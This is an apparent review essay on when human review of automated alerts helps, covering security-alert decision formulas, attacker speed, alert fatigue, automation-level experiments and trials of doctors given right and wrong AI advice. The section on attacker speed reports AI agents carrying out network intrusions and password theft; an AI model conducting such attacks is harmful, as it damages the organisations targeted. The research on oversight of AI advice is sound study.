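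Speeding up the reviewer would not reverse the result for the laptop. Even if review were instant, wrongly dismissing 10% of real attacks would add 1 unit of loss per alert, more than the 0.64 units saved on false alarms. The reviewer would have to dismiss fewer than 6.4% of real attacks to be worth consulting. When responding to a false alarm does little harm, a reviewer can prevent little loss by stopping the response but can still cause a large loss by dismissing a real attack.

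Pauker and Kassirer reached a similar result for medical tests in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They showed that a doctor should withhold treatment when the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, treat without testing when it is above an upper one, and test only in between. Human review is like such a test because it takes time and sometimes gives the wrong answer. With the numbers above, review is the best policy for the server when p is between about 11% and 68%. For the laptop, the range is only 0.7% to 3.4%.

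The 1.8% alert falls inside the laptop's range, but the formula does not include the reviewer's time. Reviewing the alert is worth about 0.28 units more than ignoring it. If a unit is half an hour of working time, that gain is a little over eight minutes, but the check takes ten, so the company would do better to close the alert or have software gather more evidence.

### How fast attackers move

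The value of L depends on what an intruder can do between the alert and the response. One common measure of this is breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first computer they control to another. CrowdStrike (2026) reported an average breakout time of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, and 27 seconds for the fastest. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) gives the average from CrowdStrike's 2018 report as 1 hour 58 minutes.

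AI agents are shortening these times further. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told Columbus that human attackers issue dozens of commands an hour and AI agents about 1,500. In July 2026 an agent completed a full attack on one of Amazon's decoy systems in 12 minutes 42 seconds. In an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation, an agent changed tactics 29 seconds after the defences blocked it, and 17 minutes later it had copied five scrambled passwords from the server that controls access to the network. Microsoft's annual report also describes AI cutting the time needed to steal data and move through a network from days to minutes (reported in Coker, 2026, *Microsoft*).

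Other attacks leave more time. The security company Palo Alto Networks studied more than 750 serious incidents, mostly from 2025. Attackers stole data within 72 minutes in the fastest quarter of cases, down from 285 minutes the year before, and took longer in the rest, according to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026). *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the same company's researchers described an intruder who used AI agents to breach a business network in just under ten hours, work that would once have taken weeks. An analyst who responded within the first hour could still have prevented much of the damage.

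Spies are often slower still. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 122 days between break-in and discovery in espionage cases investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident response company. That figure doesn't measure how quickly intruders steal data, but if someone has been reading a company's email for four months, another hour of review probably adds little to the loss.

The times give a rough estimate of L, the harm caused by delay. Reviewing the server alert beats doing nothing as long as the delay causes less than about 111 of the 200 units of harm at stake. Suppose review takes 72 minutes, a quarter of intruders have stolen the data by then, and the theft accounts for all the harm. L is then 50, and review still leaves the company 11 units per alert better off than ignoring it. If every attack finished in four minutes, L would be the full 200, and review would leave the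 company 16 units worse off per alert, because the data would already be gone and the analyst would still sometimes isolate the server for a false alarm.

Automatic isolation isn't worthwhile for the server at 20% either, so neither policy works against such fast attacks. A human-on-the-loop arrangement might work, in which the software isolates the server at once and an analyst decides within ten minutes whether to reconnect it. If the analyst is as accurate as before, this beats doing nothing as long as a ten-minute isolation causes a loss of less than about 31 units, compared with 100 for a full one. Whether the loss is that small depends on the server. Ten minutes offline might be acceptable for an online shop but not for a hospital in the middle of an emergency.

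Most of these speeds come from companies that sell automated defences, and their reports feature the fastest cases. The formula uses the average loss over all the real attacks behind one kind of alert, which can't be worked out from a record time of 27 seconds. The times also start at different points. Breakout time is measured from the first break-in, so part of it may have passed before any alert appears.

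A slow response can matter as much as the speed of the attack. In September 2026 AI agents attacked the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run non-profit. The institute detected the attack in 19 minutes, Columbus reports, but took 19 hours to mount a first response and nine more to contain the intruder. Faster detection would have saved at most 19 minutes out of more than a day. A staffed security team should respond more quickly, since the institute's volunteers had to gather in person.

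L is harder to estimate for sepsis because the evidence on how much each hour of delay matters is weak. But a doctor's examination takes minutes, so if the doctor comes promptly, L should usually be small compared with the harm of missing sepsis altogether.

### When alerts outnumber reviewers

The formula treats s and m as fixed, but they get worse as alerts multiply. Axelsson expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would learn to ignore all alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate. Studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators would lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings were false. No comparable experiments on intrusion alerts existed in 2000. Ndichu and colleagues now define alert fatigue partly by how far an analyst's accuracy falls during a shift and what share of alerts nobody investigates.

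If fatigue makes the reviewer stop 60% of false alarms instead of 80%, and dismiss 40% of real attacks instead of 10%, reviewing the server alert goes from 16.4 units better than doing nothing to 10.4 units worse. Review is still better than automatic isolation, so a company that compared only those two policies would think its reviewers were doing well.

Fatigue can also raise or lower both s, the share of false alarms the analyst stops, and m, the share of attacks the analyst misses. An analyst who dismisses everything stops every false alarm but misses every attack, which has the same effect as switching the detector off. If the analyst instead approves everything, both shares fall to zero. The company then gets an automatic response with a delay, though its records would show human review in either case.

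Even careful reviewers can run out of time. Five analysts who each work eight hours and spend ten minutes per alert can read 240 of the 1,018 daily alerts. If they choose alerts at random and nobody acts on the rest, the company gets less than a quarter of the benefit of full review. Sorting alerts by risk would help if it placed real attacks near the top.

Some advice about fast attackers adds to reviewers' workload. Kutscher reports that criminals who break into a network often pass their access to a second group, which then carries out the main attack. The median time for this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, largely because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Kutscher therefore recommends treating routine malware alerts as urgent. In the formula, a minor alert now has a larger B and L. But if people must handle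 all these alerts urgently, they have less time for each, and s and m get worse. Removing the malware automatically would avoid this where a mistaken removal does little harm.

The formula also treats each alert as a separate event. A real attack often sets off several, so an analyst who dismisses the first may catch the second, and the loss from a wrong dismissal may be less than B. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies that use waiting time to avoid both acting on every signal and ignoring them all. Waiting for a second alert can greatly strengthen the evidence. In the earlier example, a second alert that was fully independent of the first would raise the probability of an attack from 1.8% to about 94%. Alerts are rarely fully independent, however, because an unusual but harmless log-in may trigger the same detector twice. Waiting also gives a real intruder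 more time.

Attackers can also cause false alarms on purpose. Axelsson cites a 1948 work for the advice that a burglar should tackle an alarm during normal working hours, when staff are used to false alarms. An intruder who floods a security team with harmless alerts can lower the share of alerts that are real and tire the reviewers. If the response is automatic, the intruder can instead try to trigger a false alarm that makes the company disconnect its own servers.

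## Laboratory studies of automating the warning and automating the choice

How well a person handles an alert may depend on how much of the work a machine has done. Psychologists study this by giving people the same task with different amounts of automation and then making the automation fail. Some of these experiments compare a machine that only reports a problem with one that also chooses the response, so they come closest to testing the view that the machine should only warn.

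### Experiments with wrong advice

*Status or recommendation* (Crocoll and Coury, 1990) used a simulated air-defence task in which people decided whether to engage approaching aircraft. A status display identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, while a recommendation display advised whether to fire. Both helped when they were correct. Wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong identifications, even though identifying an aircraft as hostile seems close to advising someone to fire on it.

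*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) reports a similar comparison with 27 pilots. Each pilot flew 20 simulated landing approaches in icy conditions. The location of the ice matters because a pilot should push the nose down if ice stalls the wing but pull it up if ice stalls the tail. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed what to do.

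Accurate information from either display helped the pilots. With inaccurate information, both groups did worse than the pilots who had no aid, especially the group with the command display. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. But their results also show that keeping the choice protects people only partly, because a pilot who wrongly believes that the ice is on the tail will choose the wrong manoeuvre even if the display doesn't recommend one.

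Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested people on a military command task, in which they matched enemy targets with friendly units that could attack them. One kind of aid organised the information for this choice, and three others recommended choices. The aids were right either 60% or 80% of the time. Wrong recommendations lowered people's accuracy more than wrong information did, and this gap was wider with the more reliable aids, perhaps because people had less reason to check them. If a company waits until its software is nearly always right before letting it recommend responses, there will be fewer errors, but its analysts may miss a larger share of them.

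### The 2014 meta-analysis

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. The experiments came from fields such as aviation and process control, and each compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers counted automation as greater if the machine did more of the work within one of the four stages or took over a later stage. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by how well people did. They gave the same rank to conditions that did not differ significantly.

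To compare the rankings, the authors used Kendall's tau, which runs from +1, when every pair of conditions falls in the same order in both rankings, to −1, when every pair falls in the opposite order. They averaged it across the experiments that measured each outcome:

| Outcome as automation increased | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +.51 |
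| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.24 |

More automation generally went with better performance while the automation worked and worse performance after it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" means degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) give the example of a system that helps surgeons find their way during an operation. They expect a highly automated version to help surgeons more than a less automated one while it works, but to leave them worse off when it fails.

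Six of the 18 experiments compared automation that helps with analysis with automation that helps choose or carry out an action. In these six, the average tau was +.68 for routine performance and −.90 after a breakdown, both stronger than in the full set. The authors concluded that harm is most likely when automation moves from analysing to selecting, which they called a "critical boundary". They recommended keeping people involved "at least to some extent" in choosing and carrying out actions if recovery from a failure is a serious concern.

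The −.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, with taus of −1 and −.82. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them, Manzey and Onnasch, also co-wrote the meta-analysis. Both experiments used a simulated spacecraft in which students kept the cabin air within safe limits while an aid helped them deal with faults. The experiments on pilots and air defence were among the four without this measure. The comparison also came after the main analysis, during a search for factors that might explain the differences between studies, so it can suggest a boundary but not confirm one.

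Ranks also don't show the size of an effect. A tau of −1 could describe people who took two seconds longer to recover or people who crashed. A designer deciding whether to automate a choice needs to know how much people gain and lose. Suppose automating it gains 2 units each time the machine works and loses 30 each time it fails. Automation is then worthwhile if the machine fails in fewer than one case in 16. If each failure loses 300 units instead, the limit is about one in 150, even though the tau could be the same.

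Performance "after a breakdown" meant how well people did the task by hand once the aid had stopped working completely. Hospital and security software often fails differently, by giving a plausible wrong answer with no visible sign of a fault. A doctor whose sepsis software has crashed knows to check the patients without it, but may not suspect a failure if the software wrongly says "start antibiotics". The meta-analysis counted errors caused by wrong advice as signs of poor awareness, not as poor performance after a breakdown. The experiments on pilots, air defence and military command are therefore more relevant to alerts than the −.90, and they also support automating the warning but not the choice.

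### Why choosing might help people recover

Onnasch and her co-authors suggest that choosing an action keeps a person aware of the situation. They draw on the generation effect, the finding that people remember what they produce themselves better than what they only read. An operator who chooses each action has to take in the state of the system, and can use that knowledge when the automation stops.

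Their own evidence for this explanation was mixed. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. A thesis on air traffic control, *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*, provides more direct support. People took longer to detect a coming collision when unreliable automation had handled the later stages than when it had only gathered information. Low awareness of the aircraft's altitudes and destinations helped explain the delay.

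*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, reports a moderate association between awareness and task performance. This fits the explanation, but the association could also arise because skilled people tend to be both more aware and better at the task.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes another experiment, in which a computer located and identified the target while pilots controlled weapon release. The pilots responded faster on a monitoring task than they did under full automation. The paper recommended leaving weapon release to pilots on the basis of performance alone, without relying on a moral argument about who should decide to fire.

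The loss-of-awareness explanation fits some jobs better than others. Pilots and air traffic controllers follow a situation continuously, so they can lose track of it when a machine takes over. A Tier 1 analyst may know nothing about the payroll clerk's account until an alert arrives, and so may have little awareness to lose. A doctor who has seen the ward patient every morning since her operation is more like the pilot.

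There may also be ways to keep people aware without leaving every choice to them. In a 2021 talk at NASA, Wickens said that transparency, or letting people see what the automation is doing and why, can reduce the harm from highly automated systems. The 2014 meta-analysis found no benefit from clearer displays, but it included too few experiments to rule one out.

### When the warning itself fails

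Two experiments from the University of Western Australia tested what happens when software misses a problem. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students manage simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. The students had to prevent conflicts, in which two aircraft would pass too close to each other.

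For half of the students, the software highlighted pairs of aircraft flying at the same altitude on converging paths. The students then judged whether each pair would conflict and, if so, intervened. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. In both groups, it failed to deal with 6 of the 30 conflicts, so the students had to find and resolve those without help.

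The students who had been making their own choices resolved the missed conflicts 12.1 seconds sooner on average. However, they were no more likely to resolve them, and they raised more false alarms. A difference of twelve seconds would rarely matter for a patient with possible sepsis, though it could matter a great deal when two aircraft are about to conflict.

Students in both groups did worse when they were busier. When a student rated their workload one point above their own average on a ten-point scale, their odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by about 43%. A one-point rise in fatigue lowered the odds by about 29%. If people choose the response to every alert, the extra work could therefore make them worse at catching problems the software misses. In this experiment, though, the group that made its own choices did not report significantly more work or fatigue.

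In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people highlighting, automatic resolution or both, and made the automation fail once. When the resolution failed but the highlighting still worked, people with both aids noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people with automatic resolution alone, and their miss rate was 8 percentage points lower.

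The result reversed when the highlighting failed. People who had only highlighting, and so chose every response themselves, had a miss rate 42 percentage points higher than people who had only automatic resolution. When both kinds of automation failed together, the miss rate was 15 percentage points higher than with automatic resolution alone. Bowden and colleagues suggest that people relied too much on the highlights to tell them where to look.

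This is a serious problem for the common view, because leaving the choice to a person can help only if that person knows there is a choice to make. The highlighting also failed in the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, but it failed six times instead of once, which may have taught the students to keep looking for conflicts themselves.

The results also suggest that warnings are useful even when software chooses the response. A company that lets software isolate laptops could keep a separate detector running, so that analysts notice if the software fails to isolate one that it should. This would help less if the detector and the software relied on the same data, because they might then fail together.

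In both experiments, the students either chose the response themselves or watched the software act. Neither experiment tested the arrangement now common in security software, in which it proposes a response and a person approves it.

### The dispute over realistic work

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students who had just learned the task. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, argue that such experiments are a poor guide to complex work. Only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students, and in one of those, military personnel did a task outside their expertise.

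Those four experiments showed no consistent pattern. More automation improved routine performance among Sarter and Schroeder's pilots, worsened it in the experiment with military personnel working outside their expertise, and made no significant difference in the other two. The experiment with air traffic controllers showed no significant effect on any measure.

This may be partly because experts are hard to recruit. The meta-analysis ranked two conditions as equal unless they differed significantly, so a small experiment could easily score zero even if automation had a real effect. One of the experiments that scored zero had only three people at each level of automation.

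Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that designers can put automation on a single scale. They cite several airlines that adopted fixed levels of cockpit automation and later dropped them. Pilots use features such as the autopilot and automatic throttle in different combinations, which do not form a simple order from less automation to more.

The two researchers then ran their own test, described in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full nuclear power plant simulator, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. During the procedures, a valve failed to close. Greater automation had no significant effect on how well the crews dealt with the fault or on their workload. Contrary to the lumberjack effect, their awareness of the situation rose with more automation.

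Wickens and colleagues object that the fault was in the plant, while the computer support kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns what people do when their support fails, and working support might well help them manage a faulty valve. They also question the measure of awareness, which asked the crews how important various readings were, because an operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open.

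They also point out that the experiment had only eight crews, so it might have missed a real difference. It did not measure routine performance, so it could not show the trade-off between routine work and failures. They add that the crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them less involved, which Jamieson and Skraaning discounted because performance had not changed.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and still concluded that evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex work is lacking. Wickens and colleagues call the question open.

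For alerts, the objection about the valve is the most important. A real fault with a working aid resembles a correct sepsis alert, so the nuclear experiment is weak evidence of how experienced people respond when the machine is wrong. But Jamieson and Skraaning are right that evidence from professionals is scarce. Of the three experiments on wrong advice, only the one on icing tested professionals, and just 18 of its 27 pilots had an aid that could mislead them.

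## Experiments in which doctors receive right and wrong AI advice

Experiments in medicine partly make up for this shortage of professionals. Researchers show doctors recordings, scans or written cases with an AI's advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and measure how often the doctors follow it. In most of these experiments, doctors make a diagnosis rather than choose a treatment. The results are therefore fairly direct evidence of whether doctors can catch an AI's errors, but only indirect evidence of whether doctors should choose the response.

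### A heart-sound detector that stops working

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors notice when a reliable system breaks down. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with help from an AI.

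The researchers told everyone that the AI was 96% accurate, but they had scripted its advice, which was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For those last ten, they also paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong.

Half of the participants saw the AI's advice before they answered. The other half had to classify each sound first and could revise their answer after seeing the advice. Making people answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, and it also let the researchers measure how well they did without help.

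With the AI's advice, average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Tossing a coin would have scored 50%, because half the sounds in each block were normal. The first answers, given without the AI's advice, did not become significantly less accurate, so harder recordings can't explain the fall.

Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned the declining reliability without being asked. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 37.5% said they had noticed it getting worse.

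The decline may have been hard to spot because doctors can't judge an AI's accuracy well from a few recordings. Suppose a doctor working alone classifies 80% of sounds correctly and makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's. The two will disagree on about 26 sounds in 100 if the AI is 90% accurate, and about 44 if its accuracy drops to 60%. Over ten recordings, disagreements would rise from two or three to four or five, and the doctor doesn't know who is right in any of them. A hospital that pooled 1,000 cases would see disagreements rise from about 260 to 440, which is hard to miss. Schlicker and colleagues likewise suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy doctors to detect a malfunction.

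The same arithmetic doesn't explain the last block, where such a doctor would disagree with the AI on eight sounds out of ten. The participants seem to have doubted themselves. Their confidence in their own first answers fell over the experiment even though those answers were no less accurate, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to question their own judgement when they should have questioned the AI.

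They also propose two ways to define successful oversight. A doctor and an AI working together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the doctor alone. In the first block, the participants did worse than the AI, which was 90% accurate. In the other three, they beat the AI but did worse than people had done without it. A hospital should consider removing the doctor's review if it makes a good AI's results worse, and should switch off the AI if it makes a good doctor's results worse. To choose between these changes, the hospital needs to know how well its AI is currently working.

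Real malfunctions are usually less extreme than a fall from 90% to zero within 40 cases. A doctor at the bedside can also check vital signs and talk to the patient, which might make errors easier to catch. But that doctor has less time and more distractions than someone wearing headphones in a quiet room.

### Wrong advice from chatbots, colleagues and risk scores

Chatbots can mislead even doctors who have studied their weaknesses. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. The researchers left the recommendations unchanged for one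 group and inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for the other.

Graders who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next tests. Physicians who received some wrong advice scored about 14 percentage points lower. They put the correct diagnosis first in 76% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. These figures are averages over all six cases, so if the errors affected only the cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

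Half of the advice was wrong, which is far more than a hospital would probably tolerate, so the 14 points don't measure the harm a chatbot does in practice. The trial also can't show whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none, because it had no group without a chatbot.

A sceptic could object that bad information from any source lowers accuracy, so the problem isn't specific to AI. A doctor who trusts a specialist's mistaken letter may also reach the wrong diagnosis.

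An earlier experiment supports this objection. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Each participant received wrong advice on two of the eight cases. Wrong advice greatly lowered accuracy, and the stated source made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but they were no better at resisting it.

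Individual doctors varied. Among the radiologists, 28% rejected both pieces of wrong advice, while another 28% got both cases wrong. Among the other doctors, 17% rejected both and 42% got both wrong. Two cases per person are too few to sort doctors into types, and none of the characteristics the researchers measured predicted who would be misled. Without testing doctors first, a hospital would therefore struggle to choose reviewers who resist bad advice.

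The objection is a good reason not to treat AI as uniquely misleading, but software differs from a colleague in two ways. Doctors typically look at a case before asking a colleague for advice, as Gaube and colleagues (2021) point out, whereas software can show its answer first. A fault in the software can also affect every patient it assesses until someone finds it, while a colleague's mistake may affect only one.

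Wrong AI advice misled even very experienced radiologists, though less often than inexperienced ones, in a study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, and were shown suggested grades that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the images correctly. When they were wrong, inexperienced radiologists graded only 20% correctly and very experienced ones 45.5%.

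*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* bears more directly on who should choose the response, because it measured how trainee breast radiologists decided to manage patients as well as how they read the images. The trainees saw an estimate of the patient's cancer risk that was either right or deliberately wrong. With wrong estimates, the share of correct management decisions fell from 84% to 67%. The share of correct BI-RADS grades fell from 73% to 62%, a smaller drop that could be due to chance.

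The estimate only reported a state, but a wrong estimate still changed what the trainees chose to do, much as wrong status displays misled the pilots in the icing experiment. Most of the fall in diagnostic accuracy came from less experienced trainees.

Two experiments published in PLOS Digital Health in July 2026 suggest that doctors can struggle to discover a faulty AI by watching what later happens to their patients. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes how the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues asked doctors to judge a treatment for an invented disease. An AI had wrongly sorted the patients into those who were highly sensitive to the treatment and those who were not.

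In the first experiment, the treatment worked moderately well for everyone, but the doctors judged it highly effective for patients labelled "highly sensitive" and moderately effective for the rest. In the second, patients recovered just as often without the treatment, and the doctors made the same mistake. They did no better than the laypeople in an earlier study by the same researchers.

DHInsights calls this "professional laziness", but Viñas attributes it to a causal illusion, the belief that one event causes another when it doesn't. This could affect hard-working doctors too. A doctor who gives a drug to nearly everyone with a certain label will see many of them recover and have few untreated patients for comparison. Doctors who follow the AI may therefore gain experience that seems to confirm its advice.

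### Attempts to make doctors more critical

Schlicker and colleagues found that participants who answered before seeing the AI's advice were about as accurate over all 40 recordings as those who saw the advice first. Before the experiment, the researchers had recorded a prediction that answering first would help, as it should if doctors go wrong because they see the AI's answer too early. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, participants who had answered first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first.

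All the advice in that block was wrong, so participants who switched to the AI's answer gave up a correct one. They did so even though they had first formed their own judgement, as cognitive forcing requires. Answering first may have made each disagreement more obvious. An already unsure listener whom the AI contradicts eight times out of ten may conclude that they are bad at hearing murmurs.

The 13-point gap is weak evidence that cognitive forcing does harm. Scores varied so much within each group of 24 that a gap this large in one block could have arisen by chance. A safer conclusion is that the procedure didn't help with this task. Schlicker and colleagues add that it may still help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, although it takes longer.

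By contrast, an experiment on skin conditions found that people deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, reports that Orson Xu and colleagues had nearly 800 people, ranging from laypeople to primary care physicians, make diagnoses with an AI that explained its reasoning in plain language. The effect held even for physicians, especially when the suggestion came with an explanation.

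In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared giving doctors AI advice before and after they answered. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case independently, then compare its diagnoses with the doctor's, point out disagreements and criticise each diagnosis. Seventy American physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. The physicians scored 75% on average without AI, 82% when they consulted it after answering, and 85% when they saw its analysis first.

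The researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of ten points, so it was too small to distinguish 82% from 85%. But the physicians who saw the AI first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps, which is less likely to be chance. The 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who then consulted the AI, so part of their improvement may come from looking at the case twice.

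The doctor's answer also influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor answered first and in 3% when the AI did. This happened even though the chatbot was instructed to disregard the doctor's view. Having the doctor answer first protects the doctor's independence but can therefore reduce the AI's, unless the software finishes its analysis before it receives the doctor's answer.

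Explanations might also help, since doctors could use them to find the flaw in the AI's reasoning. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* points out that most earlier studies checked whether a model's diagnoses were correct and neglected how its explanations affect physicians.

In Xu's experiment, explanations from a language model raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. If both figures are percentage points, the explanations improve laypeople's average accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 62% of the time. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation, but medical students deferred more. Xu suggests that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while other people treat it as part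 of the evidence.

Studies of other kinds of explanation also have mixed results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 53 studies in which the AI showed its reasons or its uncertainty, for example by highlighting part of a scan. In 38 of them, these displays made the AI easier to interpret and improved accuracy. In 22, some formats added to people's mental effort or made them rely on the AI too much. These counts add up to 60, so at least seven studies found both benefits and drawbacks.

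Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested warnings about particular AI answers. They showed six cases to 72 physicians with AI training. Each case came with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw a nudge, a cue meant to steer their attention without restricting their choices. It showed ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus a rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. Each rating was an average across three language models from different families.

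Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 points higher. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be small. The nudge might recover about half of the 14-point loss seen in the group's earlier trial, but the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and did not share a comparison group.

The traffic light is in effect a second detector that checks the first. It works if the other models don't share ChatGPT's mistake, and they probably won't if a researcher planted it by hand. But models trained on similar material may share the errors ChatGPT makes on its own. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure. Schlicker's results suggest that a general figure does little good by itself, because participants kept trusting a system with an advertised accuracy of 96% after it had stopped working.

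| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Quality of the AI's advice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlicker and colleagues | Answering before or after seeing the advice | 90% right, falling to 0% | No overall benefit from answering first |
| Columbia DBMI | Answering before or after seeing the advice | Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | More deference when the advice came first |
| Everett and colleagues | AI first or second, with a comparison of both views | No planted errors; 87% when scored alone | 85% with AI first, 82% with AI second, 75% without AI |
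| Qazi and colleagues | A warning based on three other models | Planted errors in three of six cases | 7.6 points higher with the warning |

Distinguishing deference from accuracy resolves some of the disagreement over order. Following the AI is a mistake only when the AI is wrong. In Everett's trial, the AI usually did better than unaided doctors, so a procedure that made doctors follow it more often would tend to raise their scores. In Schlicker's last block, following the AI could only lower doctors' scores.

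The conflict between Xu's results and Schlicker's is harder to explain this way, because both experiments included wrong advice. The difference may come from the tasks. A primary care physician can look at a rash again and compare it with the AI's stated reasons. Schlicker's participants rated their skill at listening to hearts as middling, heard short heart recordings from people they couldn't examine, and were told only "normal" or "abnormal", without reasons.

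Committing to a judgement may protect only people who have good grounds for it. If so, cognitive forcing would suit the doctor who examines the surgical patient for sepsis better than a Tier 1 analyst who sees one unfamiliar log entry. None of these experiments tested security analysts.

### Whether a doctor improves on the AI alone

Everett's AI scored 87% on its own, slightly higher than the doctors who worked with it. Chance could explain a gap this small, but other trials have found larger ones. The review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

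That trial used the same cases and scoring as Everett's, and the unaided doctors scored about the same in both trials, as did the AI alone. Everett and colleagues therefore credit the improvement to their chatbot's design. But 32% of the doctors in the 2024 trial had never used generative AI before, compared with 8% in Everett's, so greater familiarity could explain some of the gain.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone addressed the question more broadly. According to Nielsen's *AI Stigma*, it covered 370 results from 106 experiments. Schlicker and colleagues cite it for both failures they observed, in which people reduce the accuracy of a good AI and a poor AI makes people less accurate than they are alone. The experiments in the meta-analysis predate current models, so its averages may not apply to them.

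More recent reviews have found similar results in medicine. Strong and colleagues reviewed 140 studies, 86% of which reported positive results for people working with AI. But the studies usually compared them with people working without AI, which can't show whether the person was needed. Of 67 diagnostic studies that made this comparison, only 36 also reported how the AI performed alone. Strong and colleagues also cite a synthesis of 52 clinical studies, which found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that the combination seldom has the full advantage of both.

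A short calculation shows what a reviewer has to achieve. Let a be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its wrong answers that the doctor corrects, and d the share of its right answers that the doctor changes to wrong ones. The doctor improves on the AI when:

(1 − a)c > ad

An AI that is 83% accurate gives 83 right answers and 17 wrong ones in 100 cases. To avoid lowering that accuracy, a doctor must correct wrong answers at nearly five times the rate at which they change right answers to wrong ones. For an AI that is 95% accurate, the ratio must be 19 to 1.

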